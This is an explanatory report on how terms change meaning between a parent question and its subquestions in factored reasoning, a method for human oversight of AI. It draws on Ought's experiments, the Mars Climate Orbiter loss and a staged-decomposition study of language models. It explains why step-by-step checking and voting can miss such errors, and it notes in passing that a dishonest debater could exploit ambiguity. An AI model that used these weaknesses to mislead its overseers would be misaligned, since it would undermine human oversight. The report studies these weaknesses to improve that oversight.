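# Semantic drift of terms between questions and subquestions in factored reasoning

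## What is factored reasoning, and what does it mean for a term to drift?

Factored reasoning is a method of answering a hard question by splitting it into smaller questions, giving each to a separate person or a separate copy of a language model, and combining the answers. Whoever answers a small question sees little besides that question. By 2018, AI safety researchers had taken up the method because they wanted people to be able to supervise AI systems whose work is too large or difficult for anyone to check as a whole. The method relies on words keeping their meaning when the smaller questions are passed to whoever answers them and when the answers are passed back.

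Much of the literature calls factored reasoning "factored cognition". *Factored Cognition*, a project page by the non-profit research organisation Ought, applies that term to mechanisms that divide learning and reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". The page introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes at a computer to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. The copies are as capable as you are and also have fifteen minutes each, but they live so fast that you get their answers immediately. Each copy can hand tasks to 100 copies of its own, and so on. Ought wanted to know which problems such an arrangement could solve and which, if any, it could not.

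### The question tree

In a May 2018 talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought described a version of factored reasoning carried out by people. One person opens a workspace containing a question, where they can reply, write notes on a scratchpad, or ask subquestions. A different person takes up each subquestion in their own workspace, with the same options, so a tree of questions grows down from the original question. Each person has a budget to divide among their subquestions, which limits the size of the tree. Answers pass back up until the person at the top can reply.

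The parent question is the question that somebody splits into subquestions, and a worker is the person or model instance that answers one of them. A handoff is any point where text passes from parent to worker or back.

In an invented example, a council wants to know whether its sports programme reaches most of the children in the district, and the parent question defines a child as anyone under eighteen. One worker gets the subquestion "How many children attend the programme?", counts the names on a register that lists only members under eighteen, and answers 600. Another gets "How many children live in the district?", looks at a population table, and answers 1,000. The person answering the parent question divides 600 by 1,000, concludes that the programme reaches 60 per cent of the children, and answers yes.

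Neither worker saw the whole problem, which is deliberate in Stuhlmüller's design. Each workspace receives information only through its question and the answers to its own subquestions. If each workspace goes to a new person for a short time, say fifteen minutes, nobody can build up an understanding that isn't in the record. The record can then be used to train a model to imitate the workers. A question may also contain pointers, which are references that a worker can open, so somebody can ask about a novel without pasting it into the question.

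Most of the questions and answers in Stuhlmüller's examples were a sentence or two long. He saw advantages in short messages, which are easier to automate and avoid some security risks, but he thought the right length was probably somewhat greater. He mentioned clarifying questions only as a possible extra. In the basic version, a worker who is unsure of a word has no separate action for asking the parent what it meant.

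### Why anyone would want to oversee AI this way

People can train an AI system by showing it how to do a task or by judging its attempts. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, pointed out that this stops working when a task is too complicated for a human to evaluate directly. Their alternative, Iterated Amplification, builds a training signal for a difficult problem by combining solutions to easier subproblems. They tested it in algorithmic environments, which contain little ordinary language that could be misread.

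Three years later, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tested the approach on ordinary prose in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a novel, then to summarise those summaries, up to the level of the whole book. Its human supervisors could judge its work quickly without having read the entire books. The summaries were sensible, and for about 5 per cent of the books they matched the quality of summaries written by humans. This is decent evidence that a person can supervise parts of a task without knowing the whole, but much weaker evidence that the parts will combine into a correct whole.

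Stuhlmüller's own argument was about trust. If a system reasons only by steps that people endorse, a bad outcome could come about only through a series of those steps. He called this far from a guarantee, but a much better starting point than a system trained only on results. Ought's *Factored Cognition* chapter for programmers, from a 2022 tutorial, similarly contrasts supervising final results with supervising reasoning directly. It treats factored cognition as a precondition for making a large language model's reasoning explicit enough to supervise.

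Factored reasoning relies heavily on checking each step separately. A checker who looks at one subquestion can find a mistake in its answer. But if two workers have used the same word in different senses, both answers may be correct, and the fault appears only when somebody combines them. Logicians have studied this kind of fault since Aristotle.

### Equivocation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* defines the fallacy of equivocation as an argument that exploits an ambiguous term by using it at least twice, first with one meaning and then with another. A familiar example is the argument that the end of life is death, happiness is the end of life, and therefore death is happiness.

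Each premise is defensible in some sense, since life does stop at death and many philosophers have held that happiness is life's purpose. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because "end" refers to the point at which life stops in the first premise and to what life is for in the second. The argument needs a middle term that means the same thing in both premises. Holding the meaning of "end" constant would connect the premises, but it makes one of them false. If "end" means purpose throughout, the first premise wrongly makes death the purpose of life, and if it means stopping throughout, the second wrongly equates happiness with dying.

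Stoneham (2003), in *On Equivocation*, disputes part of this account. In his view, a person who equivocates does intend a single meaning, and the argument is valid on that meaning, but the person has no reason to believe one of the premises when the word is used that way. The flaw is therefore in the evidence rather than the logic. The conclusion lacks support on either account, so it doesn't matter here which is right, but Stoneham's fits the question tree well. He extends it to single assertions, saying that somebody equivocates when they mean a word one way but their reasons support the assertion only if the word has its other meaning. In a question tree, the parent question takes the place of the speaker, and a worker's findings take the place of the reasons. The council's 60 per cent has this problem, as explained below.

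Stoneham also explains why subtle cases are hard to spot. One argument holds that equality between all people is impossible because individuals differ, that socialism presupposes equality, and that socialism is therefore mistaken. "Equality" might mean the same outcome for everyone or the same treatment for everyone. A reader can tell whether the argument equivocates only by learning the proponent's reasons for each premise. In a question tree, separate workers hold those reasons, and a worker may return only a figure, such as a headcount or a count of primes, without the definition behind it.

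*The Presumptions of Meaning* (Macagno, 2011) draws on the logician Charles Hamblin to explain why people don't define every word. Speakers and hearers presume that a word has its ordinary meaning, and keeps it throughout a discussion, until someone produces evidence to the contrary. Without this presumption, conversation would be impossible. Macagno considers words that the hearer doesn't suspect of having a second meaning far more dangerous than textbook cases such as "bank" and "duck". His example is the Obama administration's claim in 2011 that American operations in Libya were not "hostilities". The administration used the word to mean ground troops, sustained fighting and exchanges of fire, but its usual meaning includes bombing.

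Macagno treats equivocation as a strategy in which a speaker creates a misunderstanding on purpose. In a question tree, the misunderstanding can arise without anyone intending it. The parent uses a term in a special sense, and the worker assumes the ordinary one. Because their workspaces are separate, the worker can't see the evidence against that assumption.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and drift

A word or phrase is ambiguous, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) uses the term, if it has more than one meaning in the language. A term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. The encyclopedia's *Vagueness* illustrates the difference with "child", which is ambiguous because it can mean anyone's offspring or only immature offspring. In the second sense it is also vague, because no exact birthday marks the end of immaturity.

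Speakers can resolve ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend, but they can't resolve vagueness that way, because no ordinary meaning of "child" has a sharp limit. Someone who wants the word to cover exactly the people under eighteen is departing from its ordinary meaning and has to say so, as the council did in its parent question. This is a local definition, a special meaning that holds within one document or question, and it works only for readers who see it.

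Context can also change what a word applies to without giving it a second meaning. "I" refers to whoever is speaking, and the height that counts as "tall" is different for jockeys than for philosophers. Such words are at risk of drifting when a sentence moves to a workspace without that context.

Semantic drift here is a difference between the meaning that the parent question fixes for a term, called the intended meaning, and the meaning a worker used to answer a subquestion. Workers fall back on a term's default reading when nothing they can see indicates another meaning. Suppose the council's second worker used a table that defines "children" as people aged fourteen or younger. The district has 1,000 of them, so the reply was accurate. But 1,300 people in the district are under eighteen, and the programme reaches 46 per cent of them, so the right answer to the parent question was no.

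Ambiguity and vagueness are properties of a word, whereas drift happens to a word in a particular exchange. An ambiguous word can pass through a dozen handoffs without drifting if every worker chooses the intended sense, and a word with one clear ordinary meaning can drift at the first handoff if the parent question has given it a special one. Drift does not always make the final answer wrong. If the district had contained 1,100 people under eighteen, the true share would have been about 55 per cent, and the council's "yes" would still have been correct. Counting wrong final answers will therefore miss some drift.

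Careful workers alone can't prevent drift, because of how the tree is designed. Stuhlmüller models the human worker as a fixed rule that maps the visible text to an action, with no memory of anything else. If two parent questions define "child" differently but both pass down the subquestion "How many children live in the district?" with nothing attached, the rule gives both the same answer. If the definitions require different numbers, at least one parent gets a wrong one, however competent the worker is. Stuhlmüller's first step towards automation, storing the response to each context and reusing it whenever an identical context comes up, would have the same effect.

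Drift differs from two more familiar kinds of failure. If the worker had looked up the people under eighteen and copied 1,300 as 1,030, that would be a factual mistake, and a second person with the same table could catch it. If the table had left out two villages, the evidence would be incomplete. With drift, the number is correct and the evidence is complete, but they answer a question the parent did not ask.

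In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), William Saunders and colleagues at Ought described an experiment in which each judge saw a single step of an argument about a film review. They listed missing evidence and ambiguous evidence as separate reasons why judges accepted false claims. Judges accepted a claim that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread despite a ban in China. The supporting points showed only that the reviewer was glad to see the film spread, and the judges overlooked the gap. They also accepted a claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists, for which the supporting quotations mentioned "kids" and "brats". A judge who saw only those quotations could easily think they referred to teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties.

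The "kids" case resembles drift because the word's meaning shifted when it was separated from its context, but the word appeared in the evidence and not in a question that somebody had split up. The researchers also allowed one argument to appear under several causes, and some arguments listed under ambiguous evidence are also listed under missing evidence. Counting cases of drift raises the same difficulty, because a missing definition is also missing information. Drift can be distinguished from other missing information by checking whether the worker's answer would be right if the word had meant what the worker thought it meant.

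Linguists also use "semantic drift" for the change in a word's meaning over decades or centuries, and researchers in language processing use it for the errors that build up when a program extends a word list. This report doesn't use the term in either sense.

Anyone who wants to rely on an answer assembled from subanswers still needs to know how a term drifts between a parent question and its subquestions, how often this happens, and what prevents it.

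## How does a word change meaning on its way to a subquestion and back?

A term drifts in four ordinary steps. First, the person answering the parent question settles on a meaning for the term. Second, they write a subquestion that uses the term without stating that meaning. Third, a worker reads the term in its default sense and answers correctly on that reading. Fourth, the person who wrote the subquestion reads the answer as if the worker had used the original meaning.

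Whoever writes a subquestion can easily leave out what a term means because they already have the meaning in mind. "How many children live in the district?" looks complete to someone who has just decided that "child" covers everyone under eighteen.

The worker usually doesn't notice choosing a reading either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds", which could in principle mean that the same person is in every accident, but nobody hears it that way. A worker who never thinks of a second reading has no reason to ask about it, even if the rules allow questions.

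The returned answer contains even less information about what the word meant. The council's "1,000" doesn't include the word "children", so the parent applies their own meaning of the word, the only one they have.

### A variable in the wrong environment

Early Lisp programmers ran into a closely related problem. McCarthy (1979), in *History of Lisp*, recalled a function that James Slagle wrote to search a list for a part that passed some test. The function searched the rest of the list first and stored an instruction to search the first part of x if that search failed. In the stored instruction, x was a free variable, meaning that the program had to look up its value outside the instruction. By the time it did so, the search had moved further into the list and x stood for a smaller piece, so the program used that piece instead of the earlier value Slagle wanted.

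A term sent to a subquestion without its definition has the same problem as Slagle's x. His instruction was correct where he wrote it but failed because the program interpreted it somewhere else. Steve Russell fixed this by making the program carry the original values along with the function. The equivalent in factored reasoning is to send the parent question's definitions along with the subquestion.

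McCarthy admitted that he had taken the problem for an ordinary bug. Similar trouble later appeared in the language Algol 60. In compiled programs, a comprehensive solution seemed to conflict with speed, so programmers settled for a series of compromises. Factored reasoning faces a similar trade-off, since a worker who receives everything the parent knows no longer has limited context. A word's meaning can also be harder to copy than the value of a variable in Lisp, because the parent's sense of the word may depend on a whole document or on something nobody wrote down.

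### When the parent can rely on the result

The condition for avoiding drift is simple enough to write in symbols. The notation is this report's own.

Let r(t) be the meaning of a term t in the parent question Q. The parent worker splits Q into subquestions q₁, …, qₙ, and worker i reads each term t in qᵢ as meaning sᵢ(t). Let A(q, s) be the correct answer to a question q when its terms have the meanings s. If worker i makes no mistakes, it returns A(qᵢ, sᵢ). The parent worker combines the answers by some rule F, such as adding them or dividing one by another.

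Suppose that the parent has split the question properly, so that correct answers in the intended sense would combine into the correct final answer:

F(A(q₁, r), …, A(qₙ, r)) = A(Q, r)

What the parent actually works out is slightly different:

F(A(q₁, s₁), …, A(qₙ, sₙ))

The two are guaranteed to be equal if sᵢ(t) = r(t) for every worker i and every term t that affects the answer to qᵢ. If a mismatch changes even one worker's answer, they may differ. The final answer may still be right, but the quality of the split is no longer a reason to think so. The same requirement applies to terms in the answers, including units, because the parent interprets them using r too.

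A parent often can't tell in advance which terms affect an answer. If nobody in the council's district were aged fifteen to seventeen, the table of people aged fourteen or younger would have given the right number. To know the definition was safe to leave out, the parent would have needed some of the information they were asking for.

Formal work on splitting problems can avoid this condition by starting with problems that have only one reading. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) analyses debate, a method in which AI systems argue about a question and a simpler judge decides. Its tree begins with a string of zeros and ones, which is the same whoever receives it, and a fixed rule either rejects a proposed split or returns 0 or 1. Applying such results to questions in English requires the added assumption that every worker reads the words as the parent did.

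### Counting the primes up to 10

Suppose a parent wants to know how many prime numbers there are up to 10. The answer is four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The parent asks one worker how many primes there are "between 0 and 5" and another how many "between 5 and 10", then adds the replies.

For the split to work in general, 5 has to belong to exactly one range and 10 has to be included. So the parent question depends on "between" excluding the lower number and including the upper one, but neither subquestion contains that definition.

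| How the workers read "between" | Between 0 and 5 | Between 5 and 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both include both ends | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | 5 |
| Both leave out both ends | 2, 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Both leave out the lower end and include the upper (intended) | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Both include the lower end and leave out the upper | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | 4 |
| One leaves out both ends, the other includes both | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | 4 |

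When both workers include the ends, they agree on what "between" means, but the total is wrong because each has counted 5. The total is also wrong when both leave out the ends, because neither has counted 5. In the last row, the workers disagree. One returns 2 where the parent needed 3 and the other returns 2 where the parent needed 1, so the errors happen to cancel and the total is right. The test should therefore be whether each worker uses the word as the parent does, not whether the workers agree with each other.

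The fourth row's answer is also correct only by luck, because its reading leaves out 10, which isn't prime. If the task had been to count the primes up to 11 and the subquestion had been about those "between 5 and 11", the same reading would have missed 11 and given a total of four instead of five.

Two workers can choose among these four readings in sixteen ways. Eight of those give a total of 4, but only one of the eight is free of drift. Real workers might do better or worse, since people don't pick readings at random.

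Dijkstra (1982), in *Why numbering should start at zero*, compared the same four ways of writing a range. He noted that when a range includes one end and leaves out the other, the next range can begin at the number where it stops. He preferred to include the lower end. The programming language Mesa had a separate notation for each convention, and by his account three of them caused so many mistakes that Mesa programmers were strongly advised to avoid them. He gave no figures, but the case is a useful warning that programmers can make mistakes even when the notation leaves no doubt about which numbers a range contains.

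### Kinds of drift

"Between" can drift in whether it includes its endpoints, but the most common textbook case is probably a word with both a technical and an ordinary sense. A parent asking how many kinds of fruit a garden produces may be thinking as a botanist, who counts tomatoes and cucumbers as fruit. A worker who thinks as a cook will leave them out.

A word can also have more than one technical sense. *On Ambiguity* (2026) examines the meanings of "fraction" and considers replacing an ambiguous term with several new, more precisely defined ones. The choice of meaning can change a count. If a fraction is something written with one number over another, six fractions between 0 and 1 have a denominator of 4 or less. If a fraction is the value of such an expression, there are five, because 2/4 and 1/2 have the same value.

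In drift of scope, a sentence's meaning can change even though every word in it means the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the argument that all bachelors are necessarily unmarried and John is a bachelor, so John is necessarily unmarried. One worker could confirm the first premise, meaning that nobody can be a bachelor and married at the same time, and another could confirm the second. A parent who concludes that John could never have married has moved "necessarily" from the connection between "bachelor" and "unmarried" to John himself. Defining "bachelor" more carefully wouldn't help, so the meanings in r have to include how the parts of a sentence fit together.

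Counting questions have a similar weakness. Another of the encyclopedia's examples, "Sam and Jess brokered deals", may describe deals they made together or deals each made alone. If they made three deals together and each made two alone, a worker asked how many deals Sam and Jess brokered could reasonably answer three, four or seven.

Sometimes the meaning of a word is clear and only the thing it refers to changes. *TriQua* (2026), a paper on checking the factual accuracy of text, includes instructions for spotting words that need outside context once a claim stands alone. It lists "other", "another", "the remaining" and "such", and gives "The President" of a local club as an example of a familiar title that refers to someone in particular. A worker asked "When did the president take office?" with no mention of the club will probably answer about a head of state. "How many other members voted?"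 is even harder to answer, because the worker doesn't know whom to leave out.

Symbols can change meaning in the same way, because people reuse the same few letters. Suppose a parent question about a water tank uses h for the tank's height, 3 metres. A worker answering a subquestion about how fast the tank drains uses h for the water's depth, 1 metre, and replies that the tank loses 2h litres a minute. Whoever answers the parent question then substitutes 3 for h and gets six litres a minute instead of two.

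Drift can also happen entirely on the way back. Suppose a parent asks whether a drug reduced patients' pain. The worker reads a trial and replies "Yes, significantly", meaning that the result was unlikely to be due to chance. The parent takes "significantly" to mean "a lot" and recommends the drug. They understood the question in the same way, so rewriting it would not prevent the misunderstanding about "significantly".

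### Mars Climate Orbiter

In a well-known example of an answer changing meaning on its way back, NASA lost a weather satellite in September 1999 as it was about to enter orbit around Mars. The spacecraft fired small thrusters to remove momentum that had built up in its flywheels, and each firing slightly altered its path. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss to a file in which ground software recorded the size of these pushes. That software wrote the numbers in pound-seconds, but the navigation software read them as newton-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor.

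The firings took place 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected, so small errors built up over a nine-month journey. The navigators had aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometres on the first pass. When they later corrected the units, they calculated a closest approach of 57 kilometres. Engineers thought the spacecraft could survive no lower than 80 kilometres.

The numbers in the file were accurate in pound-seconds, so this was drift. Unlike the council's second worker, the orbiter's two teams had a written specification, which called for newton-seconds. The navigators followed it when they read the numbers, but the people who produced the file did not. NASA's investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end. The shared definition failed because nobody checked that both teams were using it.

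The error was also hard to see from its effects. The navigators could directly measure only motion along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and most of the push was at right angles to that line. In April 1999, within about a week of starting to use the files, they noticed that something was wrong with the figures, but they did not find the cause until six days after losing the spacecraft.

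### Why checking each step misses the error

Suppose that a reviewer checks each part of the primes calculation separately, and that both workers included both endpoints. On an ordinary reading of "between", there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10, so both answers pass. The parent's combination also passes, because splitting the numbers up to 10 at 5 is sensible and 3 + 2 = 5. The final answer is still wrong, because both workers counted 5.

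The reviewer has read "between" in two ways without noticing. They judged the workers' answers by the reading that made those answers correct, and the split by the reading that made the split correct. In the notation above, the checks on the workers confirm that each returned A(qᵢ, sᵢ), and the check on the split confirms that F would work for answers based on r, but nobody has compared sᵢ with r. Using a different reviewer for each piece makes this comparison less likely, because no single reviewer then sees both readings.

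Extra reviewers add little if they interpret the word the same way the worker did by default. Ten people who look at the council's population table will all confirm that it lists 1,000 children. A dishonest debater could choose an ambiguous word on purpose, but honest workers can cause the same error by accident.

A reviewer can catch drift by looking at evidence of which meaning the worker used. If the workers had returned "2, 3, 5" and "5, 7" instead of two totals, the repeated 5 would have made the mistake obvious. The council's headcounts would not show an overlap like this, so they would need a different check, such as asking for the age range behind each number.

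Checking a single component could have saved the orbiter, if the checker had the specification. In a later safety message, NASA (2009) blamed a verification process that didn't confirm that the software met its requirements. Someone who compared the file with only the thruster data could have found the arithmetic flawless, but would have found the error if they also had the line about newton-seconds. The spacecraft's computer also calculated the velocity changes in metric units and sent them to Earth. The 1999 investigation concluded that comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the problem, but the navigators didn't learn that the figures existed until long after launch.

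So step-by-step checking can catch drift, but only if the definition reaches the person who checks the step.

### What happens when workers split the question again

When a worker splits a subquestion further, their reading of a term becomes the intended meaning for everyone below. A worker three levels down can read the term exactly as the worker directly above them did and still be far from what the original question meant.

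In the council example, the worker who is asked how many children live in the district might ask how many pupils attend each of its schools, which leaves out children too young for school. A lower worker then counts the pupils at one school, including several nineteen-year-olds and a few pupils who live outside the district. The count is correct for the question this worker received, because those pupils do attend the school. But the worker sees neither the word "children" nor the age limit of eighteen, and so cannot restore them.

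Opportunities for drift add up quickly. If every question has three subquestions and the tree is four levels deep, there are 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 subquestions and, counting the replies, 240 handoffs. The risks at these handoffs aren't independent, because once a definition has dropped out near the top, every worker below may fall back on the same default reading. A single omission there can affect a whole branch, while one near the bottom may affect only one small number. It is therefore hard to calculate the risk for a whole tree by multiplying a single error rate, even where researchers have measured one.

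Language models lose a lot of accuracy when they can no longer see the original question. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave mathematics problems to 21 open-weight models and divided the work into a fixed series of stages. In one version, after the first stage, the model saw only what the previous stage had produced. In the other, it could also see the original problem at every stage. The largest gap in their main comparison was for gemma-3-12B, which solved 15.0 per cent of one set of problems in the first version and 55.5 per cent in the second. It solved 79.5 per cent when it did the work in a single call instead of in stages.

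Longer input alone doesn't explain the benefit. On another set of problems, the researchers kept the layout of the original but replaced almost all its words with blanks, and accuracy didn't improve for any of the three models they tested.

The information passed between stages also mattered. In a three-stage version of the task, Bu and colleagues instructed one stage to list the quantities in the problem and the question to be answered. When they added an instruction to keep every stated relationship between the quantities, gemma-3-12B's loss fell from 36.5 percentage points to 7.0. A number without its relationship to the others is a little like a term without its definition, since the next stage has to infer how to use it. But the experiment measured lost information of every kind, so the 40.5-point gap is not a rate of semantic drift. A model may fail because much of the problem is missing,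 even if it interprets every word correctly.

Its most useful result for drift comes from a series of stages with one handoff that lost a lot of detail. The researchers showed the original problem again to just one stage, and showing it to the stage after the loss worked better than showing it to the stage before, for all seven models on both sets of problems. On one set, showing it only to the stage before the loss was slightly worse than doing nothing. If definitions behave the same way, reminding the parent what "child" means will do little good unless the reminder also reaches the worker who has to count the children.

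## How often did terms drift when people did the decomposing?

Nobody appears to have counted how often terms drift when people split up a question, though researchers at OpenAI who ran debates between people called the problem frequent. The remaining evidence comes from a handful of trials in which people worked on one piece of a problem without seeing the rest, and from the organisers' notes on what went wrong. The most detailed trial is the January 2020 experiment on film reviews that produced the "kids" and "brats" example.

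### Judging an argument one step at a time

In each trial, an "expert", as Ought called them, read a random review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 per cent sure that the claim was true or at least 90 per cent sure that it was false, and argued for it in either case. The argument consisted of several subclaims, each supported by short quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

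The judges had not read the review. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was, assuming all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was. Ought counted a main claim as true only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

The experts wrote 51 arguments, and Ought analysed the 49 in which at least four people had judged every step. The main claim was true in 24 of these and false in 25. Judges also saw two simpler versions of each argument, one with no evidence (depth 0) and one with quotations but no subclaims (depth 1). The full versions (depth 2) had 207 steps in total, or about four per argument. Ought collected 2,722 judgments, including 1,552 at depth 2.

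Judges often disagreed about the same step, so Ought combined their estimates using a percentile and a threshold. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50, for example, a step passes if the estimate a quarter of the way up from the lowest is above 50 per cent. The table gives the results for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80 per cent of the accepted claims true.

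| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 (claim only) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Depth 1 (quotations) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Depth 2 (subclaims and quotations) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The first two rows add up to 51 arguments and the last to 49. Judges who had to guess true or false without seeing any evidence were right about only 20 of the 51 claims, so they weren't relying on what they already knew about the films.

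Ought chose the percentile and threshold separately for each version after seeing the data, which makes the results look better than they should. Accuracy under the three example settings it published ranged from 55 to 67 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for calling every claim false. The results don't show whether depth 2 was really better than depth 1. So people who see isolated steps can catch some bad arguments, but this experiment is weak evidence about how many.

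### Looking for drift among the errors

To study the mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50. This produced nine false positives (false claims it accepted based on the judges' estimates) and twelve false negatives (true claims it rejected). The researchers read these arguments and listed the reasons for each error. Ambiguous or figurative evidence contributed to three of the false positives, and an ambiguous or poorly defined claim contributed to three of the false negatives.

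Some of these six cases probably involve drift. A judge who reads a claim in a sense its author didn't intend may find the evidence lacking, and under the weakest-link rule one such judgment is enough to make a true claim fail. But neither six out of 49 nor three out of nine measures how often terms drifted.

The categories overlap too much for that. All six arguments also appear under at least one other reason. One of the false positives appears under all five reasons on its list, including a badly chosen rebuttal and a main claim that may not have been false. Three of Ought's five reasons for false negatives involve ambiguity: poorly defined claims, ambiguous or indirect evidence, and main claims of ambiguous truth. Counting arguments listed under any of the three raises the total from three to eight.

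The number of errors also depends on a setting that Ought picked. Under the settings in the table above, the judges' estimates let through only one false claim at depth 2, so ambiguity could have contributed to at most one false positive. The researchers also assigned reasons only to arguments they already knew had gone wrong. They didn't review the other 28 this way, and a word could have changed meaning in some of those without affecting the result.

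The experts had also built arguments for 25 claims they believed were false. For these, they had an incentive to pick quotations that would mislead someone who hadn't read the review. A person honestly splitting up a question wouldn't do this, so ambiguity may have been more common in these arguments than in ordinary factored reasoning.

None of Ought's categories covers a word that changes meaning from one step to the next, although this could easily happen under the design. One group of judges checked each subclaim against the quotations. Another group, usually different people, took the subclaim as given and decided whether it supported the main claim. Suppose a subclaim is that the reviewer found the ending shocking. The first group sees a quotation about gasping in the cinema and approves the subclaim, taking "shocking" to mean surprising. The second group takes it to mean offensive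 and agrees that the reviewer condemned the film, so both steps pass and the false claim is accepted.

The 49 arguments had 207 steps, so there were 158 subclaims where this could have happened. Ought published the judgments with each judge's written explanation, so somebody could compare how the two groups understood each subclaim. That comparison would come much closer to measuring a drift rate than anything in the error lists.

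### "Kids" and the banned film

Ought uses probabilities to describe what happened in cases like the "kids" example. Let S be the false claim (there, that the activists were at high school), q a supporting quotation (such as "rich kids angry at their parents") and t the whole review. Then, roughly:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The claim looks more likely than not to someone who sees only the quotation, but very unlikely to someone who has read everything. The judges reasoned sensibly from the quotations but misunderstood what "kids" meant.

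The second expert knew what the reviewer meant but had no good way to pass it on. Rebuttals had to be quotations of no more than about 200 characters, and the review revealed the characters' ages only through scattered remarks, such as a mention that one was a college graduate. A note reading "by 'kids' the reviewer means adults in their twenties" would have fit within the limit, but the rules didn't allow notes. Ought later proposed letting people write rebuttals in their own words, which would probably have fixed this case because the second expert had already noticed the problem.

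The example of the film banned in China is harder to classify. Three of the four subclaims were about the film's politics or its political reception, and only the fourth was about the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. The reviewer was in fact excited by the film's artistic treatment of history.

A judge could have accepted this argument for either of two reasons. After reading three subclaims about politics, they might have taken "the movie is spreading" to mean that its political message was spreading. That would be drift, and it would be hard to spot because "movie" isn't usually considered ambiguous. Or they might have understood the subclaim correctly but thought that excitement about the film was good enough evidence of excitement about its message, which would be a weak inference with no change of meaning. Ought treated the case as one of missing evidence that the judges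 overlooked, which fits either explanation. The estimates alone can't show which is right, though a judge's written explanation might.

### Ought's other trials

Ought had been running human trials for more than a year by then. In late 2018, it held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations (Ought, 2018). In six of the sessions, participants split up reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, generally with 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so they finished only a few.

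Ought's lessons were about time limits, software and the need for shared norms, and none were about words changing meaning. This is only weak evidence that drift was rare, because drift causes errors when somebody combines the answers, and most of these trees never reached that step. Participants in at least one session also discussed problems in a group chat, where they could have agreed, outside the tree, on what a question meant.

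Ought's relay trials in the same months did not use a tree of subquestions. As Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, each programmer worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes and then passed their notes and code to somebody new. About a hundred programmers attempted 40 puzzles and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans mention notes so messy that newcomers probably struggled to follow them. On one puzzle, a mistake in one line of code was still there at the end of a chain of 41 people.

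That mistake wasn't drift, because the line set a digit incorrectly under any reading of the puzzle. Relay players could also see the original puzzle, so they depended less on the previous person's wording than a worker in a question tree does. Restating the problem in simpler terms for the next player seemed to help. Doing so could easily change a meaning, but neither account of the trials includes a case where it did.

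Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) does mention misreading. It describes trials using album reviews from the music website Pitchfork. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between answers from two experts, one honest and one trying to deceive. The judge could question the experts, and each question went to a new judge, who also had to choose between two answers. People worked on one such tree of questions for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, without reaching a final answer.

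Ought observed that even skilled participants "might sometimes misinterpret the question or the text" and so choose a wrong answer. It gave no number for how often this happened and didn't separate misread words from other misunderstandings. It proposed giving the same subtask to several people and having them vote.

### Why more judges may not help

Voting works well when people make different mistakes. Suppose five people answer a subquestion and each has a 20 per cent chance of misreading a word, independently of the others. The majority will misread it only about 6 per cent of the time.

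Suppose instead that the parent question uses the word in an unusual sense, and that 80 per cent of people who see only the subquestion choose the ordinary one. The majority will be wrong about 94 per cent of the time, more often than one person asked alone, and adding voters would raise the error rate further. How strongly people agree on a default reading varies from word to word, and survey experiments are a better guide to that than any of Ought's trials.

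Ought's judges on the film reviews disagreed, often widely, so some may have thought of readings that others missed. Averaging their estimates would have hidden these doubts, because the average for most steps was above 50 per cent even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Using a low percentile instead gives doubters more weight. At depth 2, the 1st percentile fit best. With seven or eight judges, that is close to the lowest estimate anyone gave, so a single sceptic could almost get a claim rejected.

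This veto rejected all but one of the false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. It can catch drift if at least one judge thinks of the intended meaning. However, a single judge who misreads a sound argument can cause it to be rejected, and if the quotations lead every judge to picture teenagers instead of adults, no percentile will catch the drift.

Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019, before trying most of the fixes it had suggested for the film reviews. In a comment on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), a short post announcing the results, Wei Dai wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no later update. That seems fair, and the experiments did even less to establish how often terms drifted.

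### Strangers solving a mystery

Some researchers have tried to solve big problems by chaining together small tasks done by paid online workers. In *Dropping the Baton*, Li, Manns and colleagues (2019) hired 325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to find the target of a fictional terrorist attack from 15 intelligence reports. The first workers picked out relevant reports, the next extracted facts from them, and later workers sorted the facts by possible target, ranked the targets and wrote up the conclusion. Everyone received the same short list of known facts, including the date of the attack and the names of four terrorists.

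The target was the New York Stock Exchange. Workers who had to rely on information from earlier workers never identified it exactly, but in two of the three versions they found places nearby.

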